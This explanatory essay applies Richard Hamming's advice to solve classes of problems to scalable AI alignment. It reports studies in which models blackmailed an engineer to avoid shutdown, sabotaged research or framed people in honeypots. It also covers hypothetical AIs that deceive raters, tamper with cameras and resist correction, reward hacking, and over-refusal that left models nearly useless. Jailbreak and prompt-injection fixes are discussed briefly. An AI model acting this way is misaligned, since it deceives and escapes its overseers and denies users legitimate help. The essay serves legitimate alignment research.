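# Hamming's advice to solve classes of problems, applied to scalable AI alignment

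## What Hamming advised, and why a general problem can be easier

Richard Hamming (1915–1998) was a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories and helped found coding theory, the study of how to detect and correct errors in data. In March 1986, he spoke to some 200 staff of Bell Communications Research about why so few scientists do work that lasts. Part of his answer was to solve classes of problems rather than single ones. Hamming (1986), in *You and Your Research*, recalled resolving to "never again solve an isolated problem except as characteristic of a class".

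Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to try to do what their developers and users intend, face a similar choice. They can fix each misbehaviour as it turns up, or look for techniques that also cover misbehaviour nobody has seen yet. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued for techniques that keep working as AI systems grow more capable. His advice is only analogous to Hamming's. Hamming was discussing scientific careers, and his examples come from numerical computing, so his reasons are easiest to judge in that field.

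An instance is one particular problem, such as an integral, a faulty program, or an observed misbehaviour of one AI model. A class is a set of problems that share the features a solution depends on, including problems nobody has encountered yet. Problems can resemble each other without forming a class. For example, ten programs may crash because of ten unrelated faults, in which case no single repair will fix them all.

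### Two episodes at Bell Labs

When digital computing was new, engineers simulated physical systems mostly on analog machines, which represent quantities by things like voltages. Hamming had taken on a military job that the best analog computers could not do, a large system of differential equations, and was running it on a digital IBM 701. He was getting answers with what he called a "crummy" method, adapted from a classical one due to Milne. Then he realized that he would have to file a report, and that every analog installation would search it for flaws. The real task was to show that a digital machine could beat the analog ones at the work they were used for. So he worked out a cleaner method with a proper theory behind it. In a later written version of the talk, Hamming added that he had to change comparatively few instructions to make the switch, and that he computed the remaining trajectories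 with the new formula. The answers were the same, but other people could now use the method, and many did for some years.

The mathematics shows what "a class" meant in practice. An equation of the form y′ = f(x, y) gives the slope of a curve at each point, and the computer has to trace the curve in small steps of length h. A predictor-corrector method guesses the next point from earlier ones, works out the slope there, and uses that slope to correct the guess. Milne's version can be unstable, meaning that small errors grow from step to step when they ought to die away. Carlson (1966), in *Stable predictor-corrector methods for first order ordinary differential equations*, a master's thesis comparing such methods, contrasts the usual practice of examining special formulas with Hamming's, which investigates a whole class of them at once. Hamming began from a corrector with seven unspecified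 coefficients:

yₙ₊₁ = a₀yₙ + a₁yₙ₋₁ + a₂yₙ₋₂ + h(b₋₁y′ₙ₊₁ + b₀y′ₙ + b₁y′ₙ₋₁ + b₂y′ₙ₋₂)

If the formula must be exact for every polynomial up to degree four, the coefficients have to satisfy five equations. That leaves two of them free, say a₁ and a₂, which the designer can choose to improve stability, reduce the error or make awkward terms vanish. Setting a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0 gives Milne's corrector, and setting both to zero gives the corrector of Adams, another standard method. Hamming's own has a₁ = 0 and a₂ = −1/8. These seemingly separate formulas are all points on one plane, and a single stability analysis, with a₁ and a₂ left as symbols, covers them all. MIT CSAIL's *R. W. Hamming*, a list of his papers in the *Journal of the ACM*, dates his article on stable predictor-corrector methods to January 1959 and includes a 1966 paper on the same subject, "A class of integration formulas", written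 with R. S. Pinkham.

In the other episode, Hamming had been solving one problem after another on a machine in the attic, with a fair number of successes. One Friday he finished a job, went home and found that he was depressed because he could see his life as a long string of such jobs. After a good deal of thought, he decided to concern himself with "all of next year's problems", though he couldn't know what they would be. He still had to deliver each answer, but each job now also had to leave him better prepared for the next.

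Two stories from one career, told decades later by Hamming, for whom the policy had worked, are thin evidence for a general policy. The reasons he gave are more useful because readers can check them against other cases.

### Why generality pays

Hamming gave several reasons for solving classes of problems. A person working on a special case is often stuck in details that are irrelevant to the solution, and stating the problem generally removes them. Hamming filed the methods so that he had them ready when a similar problem came up. He also wanted others to be able to build on his work. Newton had spoken of standing on the shoulders of giants, but Hamming complained that these days "we stand on each other's feet". A narrow answer would leave the next person to do all the work again.

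These benefits depend on different conditions. Abstraction can help with a single problem that never recurs. A filed method is useful only when another problem of the same class turns up. Others can build on general work only if its author has explained it well, which is partly why Hamming cared so much about how scientists write their reports.

Abstraction is the surprising part of Hamming's advice, since it suggests that a larger task can take less work than a smaller one. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 99 in order takes 98 additions. But 1 + 99 = 100, 2 + 98 = 100, and so on to 49 + 51. That makes 49 pairs with 50 left over, so the total is 49 × 100 + 50 = 4,950.

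Nothing in that trick depends on 99. For the sum from 1 to n, write the series forwards and then backwards underneath. Each column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so twice the sum is n(n + 1), and

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

*How to solve it* (Polya, 2020), a guide to mathematical problem-solving first published in 1945, proves the same formula with a picture in which a zigzag line cuts a rectangle with sides n and n + 1 into two equal staircases, each with area 1 + 2 + … + n. Both proofs depend on the equal spacing of the terms. The pairing trick therefore works for the whole class of series with equally spaced terms, including 5 + 8 + 11 + 14, where both pairs make 19. The series 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 looks similar but is outside the class because its terms are unevenly spaced, so the outer pair makes 17 and the inner pair 13.

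Polya gives a purer example of needless detail. The task is to find a plane that passes through a given line and cuts a regular octahedron, a solid with eight triangular faces, into two equal volumes. The problem is easier if we replace the octahedron with any solid that has a centre of symmetry. The plane must pass through the line and the centre, whatever faces the solid has.

Sometimes generalizing helps by adding something. Cook, in *Making a problem easier by making it harder*, works through the integral of sin(x)/x from zero to infinity, which resists the ordinary methods. The trick is to put in a parameter α and study a whole family of integrals:

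I(α) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−αx) (sin x)/x dx

The original problem is the member with α = 0. Its value is a single number, so differentiating it would not help. The family as a whole is a function of α, and differentiating with respect to α cancels the x in the denominator. The resulting integral is easy to evaluate and gives I′(α) = −1/(1 + α²), so I(α) = C − arctan α for some constant C. As α grows without limit, I(α) approaches zero, so C = π/2 and I(0) = π/2.

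Polya's "inventor's paradox" is that the more ambitious plan may have the better chance of success. He adds that the plan must rest on "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present" and not on mere pretension. He also says that in the octahedron problem the main achievement was inventing the general problem, and solving it was a minor part of the work. Cook gives a related example from his own doctoral examination, in which his adviser rescued him by asking more and more general versions of a question until Cook saw the answer. The adviser already knew where to lead him, so each generalization was also a hint. A researcher with an open problem gets no such hints, and has to count the search for the right generalization as part of the work.

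### Is a broad job "just as easy"?

Hamming told his audience that a broad, general job is "just as easy" as a very special one. This isn't always true, and simple arithmetic shows when it is.

Suppose n problems are waiting, and a separate fix for each costs c. A general solution costs G and covers a fraction p of them. Fixing everything separately costs nc. The general route costs G + (1 − p)nc, because the cases it misses still need fixes of their own. It is cheaper when

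G < pnc,

that is, when the general solution costs less than the separate fixes it replaces.

Hamming's claim amounts to saying that G is about equal to c, so a general solution saves effort as soon as it covers a second problem. Software engineers, who face this choice constantly, tend to estimate G higher. Coding Horror's *The Delusion of Reuse and the Rule of Three* cites a rule from the software writer Robert Glass that a reusable component is three times as difficult to build as a single-use one, and that developers should try it in three different applications before they trust its generality. With G = 3c, the general solution has to cover more than three cases to save effort. If it covers only half the problems that arise, there must be more than six of them; if it covers one in five, there must be more than fifteen. If adapting it to each case also takes a quarter of c, the break-even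 point rises from three covered cases to four.

Hamming's reasons fit the same inequality. Abstraction lowers G, occasionally below c, as with the octahedron. Keeping a method for reuse spreads G over all the problems one person will meet, and publishing it spreads G over other people's problems too. A general solution can therefore be worthwhile for a field even if it wouldn't repay its inventor's effort.

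Whether a general problem is easier to solve depends on whether its cases share a structure, and Hamming's did. Every equation he fed to his integration method had the form y′ = f(x, y), whether it described a missile or a chemical reaction. AgileConnection's *What's Wrong with Software Reuse?* argues that programmers solved reuse "in the small" in the 1950s, with libraries of mathematical and data-processing routines, but that reuse on a large scale has never been solved. If so, Hamming drew his lesson from close to the most favourable field for general solutions. Glass's list of facts about software, reproduced in Coding Horror's *Revisiting The Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*, includes the claim that large-scale reuse works best in families of related systems, where the cases again share a structure.

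Even in numerical methods, Hamming's own field, general methods had limits. Carlson quotes Fox, another writer on the subject, as saying that no single method suits every differential equation and that the field needs a variety of them, "each appropriate to its particular and rather small class of problems". Hamming later stopped recommending his own method because computers had changed and better methods had come along.

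The inequality also overstates the case for the general solution in two ways. First, it treats p and n as known, when in practice somebody has to spend G before learning them. *Reusable component development* (2001), a set of University of Ottawa teaching notes, says that a general view discards case-specific detail and gives a simpler design, but that the investment is uncertain. Second, the inequality counts only c for a case that the general solution misses, which assumes that somebody notices the miss. A method that fails silently outside its class may do damage far greater than c.

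### Limits within the same talk

Hamming called a problem important only if there was a reasonable way to attack it. He said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there, although success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He refused to call them important problems because "we do not have an attack". He thought the best scientists keep in mind ten to twenty large problems that they don't yet know how to attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them.

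He also thought that eminent scientists ruin themselves by working only on great questions. Claude Shannon, he said, produced nothing comparable after information theory, and neither did Walter Brattain after his Nobel Prize for the transistor. They stopped planting the "little acorns" that grow into oaks and tried to produce another great result right away. This advice is mostly consistent with the resolution about isolated problems, because the later written version makes clear that Hamming meant small problems that seem capable of growth, not random ones. Under the resolution, a researcher can still work on a single instance if they choose and solve it with an eye to what else it might represent. It is harder to say how early anyone can recognize such a problem, and Hamming's stories help little with this because he tells them after the outcome is known.

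### Some terms from AI

Alignment concerns what an AI system is trying to do. Capability is how hard a problem the system can solve, or how long a task it can finish without help. A very capable system can still pursue the wrong aim, and it is then more dangerous than a weak one with the same aim.

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a huge number of internal values to improve the model's outputs by some measure. In training by examples, the measure is how closely the model reproduces samples of text or of good behaviour. In training by reward, a person or a program scores the model's own outputs, and the adjustment makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both methods use a finite set of cases, and neither guarantees what the model will do in a case unlike those.

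A patch is a fix for one observed failure, with no argument that it covers others. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison but complies when the user asks for the recipe as a poem. Training it to refuse that request is a patch. The class of problems to solve is harmful requests in any disguise, including disguises nobody has tried yet.

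## What it means for an alignment technique to scale

Hamming could write down the form that every equation in his class shared, but researchers who want an alignment technique to cover future AI systems can't, because most systems in their class don't exist yet. Paul Christiano addressed this by describing how future systems might differ from present ones. In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, a post of about 2015 that uses "AI control" for what is now usually called alignment, he asked for techniques that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. He was not satisfied with techniques that would eventually break down or "require continuous innovation" to keep pace.

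Christiano wanted to narrow the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can pursue other aims. A technique therefore fails if it lets a capable system pursue the wrong aim, or if it keeps a system on the right aim by making it much less capable than its rivals.

### Which progress, and how much later work

There is no single scale of capability, so calling a technique scalable means little without specifying what kinds of progress it must keep working under. Christiano began with simple, foreseeable kinds: faster computers, better optimization (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) and richer models, which can represent more complicated behaviour. For systems trained by reward, he considered the limiting case of a system that always picks the output that earns the most reward. A technique that works only because today's systems are bad at finding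 such outputs isn't scalable.

Christiano assumed that training by reward would remain dominant and that nobody would get better at designing rewards, so that he could see what makes rewards hard to design. He thought the first assumption was plausible but unlikely, and the second implausible. He compared his approach to working on safety features for a future car, where it doesn't help to assume that the car will already have every sensible one. At the time, he guessed that doing nothing about alignment would probably turn out fine. He was less relaxed by 2026, when he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent (Christiano, 2026).

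Few algorithms carry over to a very different setting unchanged, so Christiano accepts some work to adapt a general solution to each new system, as long as that work is small and predictable. He would be happy with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or that took a constant amount of work to apply to new problems. He wants to avoid inventing a new solution each time, and he objects when a technique depends on insights that nobody has had yet, or on extra work that is of unknown size or large compared with all of AI research.

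### A reward button and an imitation driver

Suppose a user asks an AI system for something and presses a button to reward it if the result is good. This is a reasonable way to control a weak system, but it starts to fail when the system becomes better at a task than the user is at judging it. Christiano's example is a world-class party planner, which would have to produce a plan that looks good to the user, even if another plan would make a better party. A more capable system could also earn reward by manipulating, deceiving or threatening the user. The user's judgment would limit how well the system could use its abilities to help the user, but not how well it could use them to protect its own supply of reward, so the gap between the two would widen as the system improved.

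Imitation stops scaling at about human level. To build a self-driving car, engineers could record an expert's actions along with the sensor readings, train a model to predict what the expert would do, and use its predictions to drive the car. Better training would bring the car closer to the expert's level, but not past it. For example, a human driver takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, and a perfect imitator would copy that delay. A system with the goals of not crashing, riding smoothly and arriving quickly could go on improving.

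The imitator never turns against anyone, but it doesn't scale, because developers would have a reason to abandon it for systems that pursue goals and would again face the problem of specifying those goals correctly. Below human level, both techniques might pass any reasonable test, so good results on current systems are weak evidence that a technique will scale.

### Secure, competitive and scalable

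Christiano later made scalability one of three requirements, along with security and competitiveness. A secure technique works even in the worst circumstances an attacker could create, so its designer needs both a record of success and an argument for why it works. A competitive technique produces systems about as capable and efficient as the best anyone could build without it. Ideally, the share of resources spent on alignment shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful.

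One reason to insist on scalability is that people misjudge when an unscalable scheme will break. When the future is uncertain, they can easily convince themselves that a scheme will probably last long enough, but it is harder to fool themselves about whether it has a breaking point at all. If researchers expect alignment to become easier with more computing power, Christiano wants them to explain how, and a precise enough explanation would itself be a scalable proposal.

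Capabilities may also change fast, especially if AI systems do much of the research, which would leave little time to devise new fixes. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects fixing reward hacks, where a model earns reward by cheating, to help for the next few model generations, but at that pace those generations may pass quickly.

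His remaining reason is that constant patching takes money and time that developers could otherwise spend making their systems more capable. AI may weaken this argument by making patches cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and the agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had trained. But the agents worked on failures that public benchmarks already measure, so the result is weak evidence about the cost of fixing a failure that nobody knows how to measure. A factor of 4.7 is also small compared with the progress Christiano has in mind.

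Christiano also wants techniques that work across a very wide range of AI methods. He argues that covering all the situations researchers can foresee is a good predictor of covering the ones they can't. This resembles Hamming's resolution about isolated problems, but a missed case matters more in alignment. Hamming could work on a case his method missed when it arrived, but developers may not get that chance if an AI system deceives them and resists correction.

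### Proposal, failure story, repair

Christiano looks for scalable techniques by imagining the worst case. He takes a proposed training method and tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the proposal, even if he doubts events would go that way. He then looks for a fix and tries to break that too. If he can't think of a failure story, he makes the proposal more detailed until he finds one or has a precise algorithm worth testing.

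One of his examples begins with human feedback. An AI system watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what the cameras will show after any action it might take. People rate predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The system then searches for plans that lead to highly rated videos.

In Christiano's failure story, the system comes to understand the world better than the people rating the videos. Some plans gain influence in ways that the system can predict but people can't see. The system could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a fiction more attractive than any real outcome. A search for videos that people will like therefore finds the fiction, even if the system has no hostility toward anyone.

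The natural fix is to give the raters AI assistants, which can point out consequences that people would miss. Christiano then tells a story in which this fails too. While learning to predict the videos, the system also learns a great deal about events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer. It learns this through an enormous search that nobody can break into pieces small enough to hand to the assistants, so the assistants can't get at the information. If the developers refuse to use the system's predictions, they lose out to less cautious competitors. But if they use them, the system can tamper with computers that the raters and their assistants can't see, and the cameras may again show events that aren't real.

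The next repair was to search for predictive models that people could understand with help. Christiano's first story of how this could fail involved an AI system that simulated the world atom by atom. The story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. It still worked with a less detailed simulation, so he still considered the proposal broken. Stories have to withstand criticism too, but whether one is plausible remains a matter of judgement, because nobody can describe a future as exactly as a computer scientist can describe a network of points on which an algorithm fails.

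With the worst-case method, researchers can often think of one way a proposal could fail in less time than it would take to find out how it would behave in practice. They can use simple, extreme cases, because the proposal has to work in those too, and they don't need to know what future AI will look like. At best, Christiano expects to end up with a convincing argument, years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, and a great deal of experimental work, rather than a proof of safety.

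In a comment on johnswentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), Emrik used the sum from 1 to 99 to illustrate Polya's inventor's paradox, that "harder" problems are sometimes easier, and suggested that this could count as an argument for worst-case alignment. Emrik reasoned that fewer solutions work across a wide range of scenarios, so there are fewer to search through, though the solution has to be more powerful. This is a good reason to try the general problem early. But Polya chose examples that had solutions, and the argument doesn't show that the general alignment problem has one.

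### Failures too rare to find by testing

A failure story shows at most that something could go wrong. Developers also need to know how often a particular model would fail in that way, and they usually find out by running the model many times.

Suppose a model does something catastrophic in response to one request in a million, and its developers test it on 10,000 randomly chosen requests. The chance that they see no failure is

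(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99.

A dangerous model that fails on about one in a million requests will pass a test of 10,000 trials about 99% of the time. The developers would need about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. After 10,000 trials without a failure, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. If the model then handles a hundred million requests a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day.

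This calculation overstates how well testing works because it assumes that the test requests resemble the ones the model will receive in use. A failure may depend on inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training examples, and the tests may not include any of those. Developers can look for such failures with a honeypot evaluation, a staged scenario that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave. But AIcrowd, a platform that hosts AI competitions, points out that a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to be fooled by one.

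Ordinary training has the same weakness. If a rare disaster never occurs in the training samples, nothing in training discourages it.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded and returned to lead in 2026, wants to estimate the rate of such failures before any occur. It would base the estimate on the model's weights, the internal values that training adjusts. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of the center's researchers, describes the plan. One algorithm would run during training and record structure as it forms in the weights. A second would use that record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and developers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

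The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how structure helps us estimate small probabilities. Suppose a detector counts an output as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions. Each condition holds for one output in a million, and we know from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent. The chance of all three is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but we can estimate the three rates separately with about three million trials and multiply them.

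The estimate is accurate only if the structure is right. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The detector also has to recognize a catastrophe, and a model smarter than the detector might fool it. The center has a planned approach to that problem but treats it separately.

The center's guiding conjecture is the Matching Sampling Principle, which holds that knowledge of a network's structure should always let an algorithm do at least as well as sampling. Let M be a network design and θ its weights. Part of the input, the context c, stays fixed while the rest, x, varies at random, and the goal is to estimate the average output. A sampler would run 1/ε² random values of x through the network, so a smaller ε means more accuracy and more work. The conjecture is that every design has an estimator G,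 and every setting of the weights has an explanation π, for which

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

Here E means an average and Var a variance. The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts, and the right side is the expected error from sampling. G must take no longer than sampling, up to a constant factor. The explanation can be about as large as the network and as hard for people to understand, since only the algorithm has to use it. The context prevents cheating, because if there were only one average to estimate, π could just contain the answer.

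G must also be "mechanistic", a term the center has not formally defined. Roughly, this means its estimates can't rely on unexamined behaviour resembling examined behaviour. Suppose the known structure of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would stay near 0, because it would be corrected only for those hundred cases, out of a huge number of possible inputs. It would rise to 1 only with an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This requirement matters for a deceptive model, whose behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

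An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so the practical version of the principle uses a second algorithm that runs alongside training and builds the explanation in about the same time as training takes. That could double the cost of training, an increase the Alignment Research Center considers small if it avoids catastrophe. Doubling the cost is still well short of Christiano's ideal, in which the overhead shrinks towards zero.

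### What the estimators can do so far

The center's main success concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of such networks when their weights are random and untrained and their inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The algorithm starts with a statistical summary of all the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. The summary consists of cumulants, which are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve. The mean after the last layer is the estimate of the network's average output.

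For a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. If an event has probability p, an estimate from N samples has a mean squared error of about p/N. Always guessing zero has a squared error of p², so sampling is worse than guessing zero when p is below 1/N. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, Wu and colleagues' algorithm kept its relative error under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, a hundred times lower than 1/N.

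The method has limits even on random networks. With eight hidden layers, it began to do worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. It also often takes longer to run despite doing less arithmetic. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that this is because nobody has seriously tried to optimize the code for hardware. The center is now offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

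Trained networks are the harder problem. With random weights, the activity in each layer stays close to a bell curve, so a few low-order terms describe it well. Training can make particular high-order terms important, and the algorithm has no way to identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, which establishes a claim for the first member of a series. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each small change in training, and the center doesn't have one yet. In 2025, it reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers, where training changes only the second.

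Christiano describes the agenda as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The other, which he considers much riskier, is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it. The random networks hardly test the riskier bet, because they have no learned behavior to explain.

Other parts of the plan are less developed. The center needs a way to handle real-world inputs, which, unlike Gaussian inputs, don't come with a formula. It also needs a mathematical definition of the behaviour it wants to reward. The Alignment Research Center post says there are many half-baked thoughts about identifying structure in trained models, but that researchers there don't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Its author expects good toy examples to be a huge help, and would regard continued failure to find them as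 "a huge red flag".

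## Experiments comparing narrow fixes with broad ones

The Alignment Research Center's estimators don't yet work on trained models, and developers have models to release in the meantime. When developers find a misbehaviour, they can train the model on examples that closely resemble it, or teach the model something more general and hope that this covers the misbehaviour too. Several experiments from 2026 compare these options.

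### Declining the bait, or giving advice

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced Claude's behavior mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas Claude acted on its own with tools such as email. They think Claude took the unfamiliar situation for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. One sign of this is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

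Researchers tested Sonnet 4 in three honeypots, scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. As a narrow fix, the researchers had Claude generate scenarios with the same structure as the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on those. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

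Next, they kept the scenarios and improved the answers. While generating the transcripts, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. In the transcripts, the model still refused to misbehave, but it was more likely to reason about its ethics and values. Training on these answers cut misbehaviour to about 3%. Increasing the data from about 30 million to 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced it to about 1%.

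The most efficient training data looked much less like the test. Each transcript shows a user facing an ethical dilemma and the model giving advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much freedom to give automated defences, since attacks now move faster than staff can approve a response. Claude discusses the trade-offs but says the people responsible for the grid should set the limit. The model has no harmful action to take, and nobody is threatening to replace it. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour than models trained on either amount of near-copies.

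Broad data did little good unless its answers were also well reasoned. As a last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 19%. Well-reasoned data that closely resembled the test could also reduce misbehaviour to 1%, but the advice was more efficient and led to better behaviour outside the honeypots.

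### Good scores that hide a problem

The behaviour outside the honeypots matters because narrow training can improve a test score without improving much else. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of all risky situations, and one in twenty of those situations resembles the developers' honeypots. Training on near-copies cuts misbehaviour in the honeypot-like situations to 1% and leaves the rest unchanged. The developers see a fall from 20% to 1%, but the overall rate is now

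0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20% = 19.05%.

Before the training, the model's behavior on the honeypots was a fair guide to its behavior elsewhere. It no longer is, so the developers have lost a warning sign and gained very little safety. The comparison made for Hamming's advice left out this kind of silent failure.

Anthropic seems to have run into this with a released model. After it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, none of which were trained on the honeypots. These models differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the narrow training. The advice experiment is better evidence because the researchers gave different data to the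 same model.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for some narrow faults, such as weakness to one jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse). If developers want to stop only that prompt, examples of it cover the whole problem. The researchers object to training directly on the blackmail test because they regard blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure.

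### Several benchmarks at once

A developer might also make a fix broader by judging it on several different tests. Chen and colleagues did this in their study of AI agents that search for ways to correct ten alignment failures in other models. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguised harmful requests by adding a string of adversarial text, using a role-play persona or rewording them. The researchers also used a held-out test, which the agents never saw, to check whether a fix carried over to new cases.

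For each benchmark b, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Here the baseline is the model's score before the new training, and the optimum is 1. If a model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the method has closed half of the gap (0.3/0.6). A negative value means the model got worse.

The agents' target was the geometric mean of these fractions (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product), so an agent couldn't get a high score by solving the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one. Suppose one method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, while another closes 50% on all three. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 60% to 50%, but its geometric mean is zero, while the second's is 50%. Even if the first method closed 1% of the third gap, its geometric mean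 would be only about 20%.

With this target, the top-scoring method for every failure also beat the original model on the held-out test. Some of those tests were quite different from the benchmarks. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing, the model used tools as an agent in the held-out test. The selected methods also reduced misbehaviour in almost all open-ended conversations in which another AI model invented new scenarios to provoke it.

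To test whether the variety of benchmarks was responsible, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, so it made the model worse on one and hardly changed the other.

The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When the researchers tested each team's winner on the three measures that team hadn't worked on, the average change was within 0.03 of zero. Developers who use Kutasov and colleagues' exception to train against one kind of jailbreak therefore shouldn't expect much protection from others.

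A fix can also be too broad. A model that refuses nearly everything will resist jailbreaks of every kind, including ones nobody has invented, but it will be useless. Some of the single-benchmark methods came close to this, and one left a model that answered only 6% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that left a model answering fewer than 58%. In their week-long run, which tackled ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a larger model, over-refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring rejected method scored 48, compared with 22 for the best accepted one.

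The main experiments used small models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and about half an hour of training on one chip. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive later training on other tasks. Their check on general ability could detect a collapse but not a modest loss, and scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Since every failure already had benchmarks, the study shows only that a fix can cover unfamiliar examples of a known failure.

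### Teaching the reasons first

Examples of good behaviour are often ambiguous because several different principles could produce the same behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two copies of a model trained on the same chats, in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, for example cream cheese to Brie. Before this training, one copy had read documents explaining these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents explaining them by a liking for American things. Each copy then learned to treat the cheese examples as part of a different class. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

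The models are trained on the documents in a stage called "midtraining", after their initial training on a huge body of text and before their training on examples of good behaviour. In the serious version of the experiment, the documents discussed a model spec, which sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. This spec explained, among other things, why fear of replacement can distort an AI system's judgment. The researchers then trained the models on simple, single-question chats and tested them as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it.

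Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on chats that included written-out reasoning about the spec, a method based on one from OpenAI researchers, left the rates at 48% and 14%. The documents alone also did far less than the combination. But the combination's main advantage may be that it needs less chat data. With enough chat data, the reasoning method caught up on Qwen3-32B, where both approaches brought misbehaviour too close to zero for the test to distinguish them.

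Kutasov and colleagues got a similar result at Anthropic. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

Other developers have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that make good choices. A second copy was trained on documents about AIs that make bad choices, and a third skipped this stage. The three differed as expected on questions close to the documents. But after training in reasoning, they did not differ significantly, on average, in tests where they acted as agents. OpenAI deliberately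 left out the later safety training, so this doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who found that documents need to be followed by examples. It does suggest that training on documents about well-behaved AIs is not enough.

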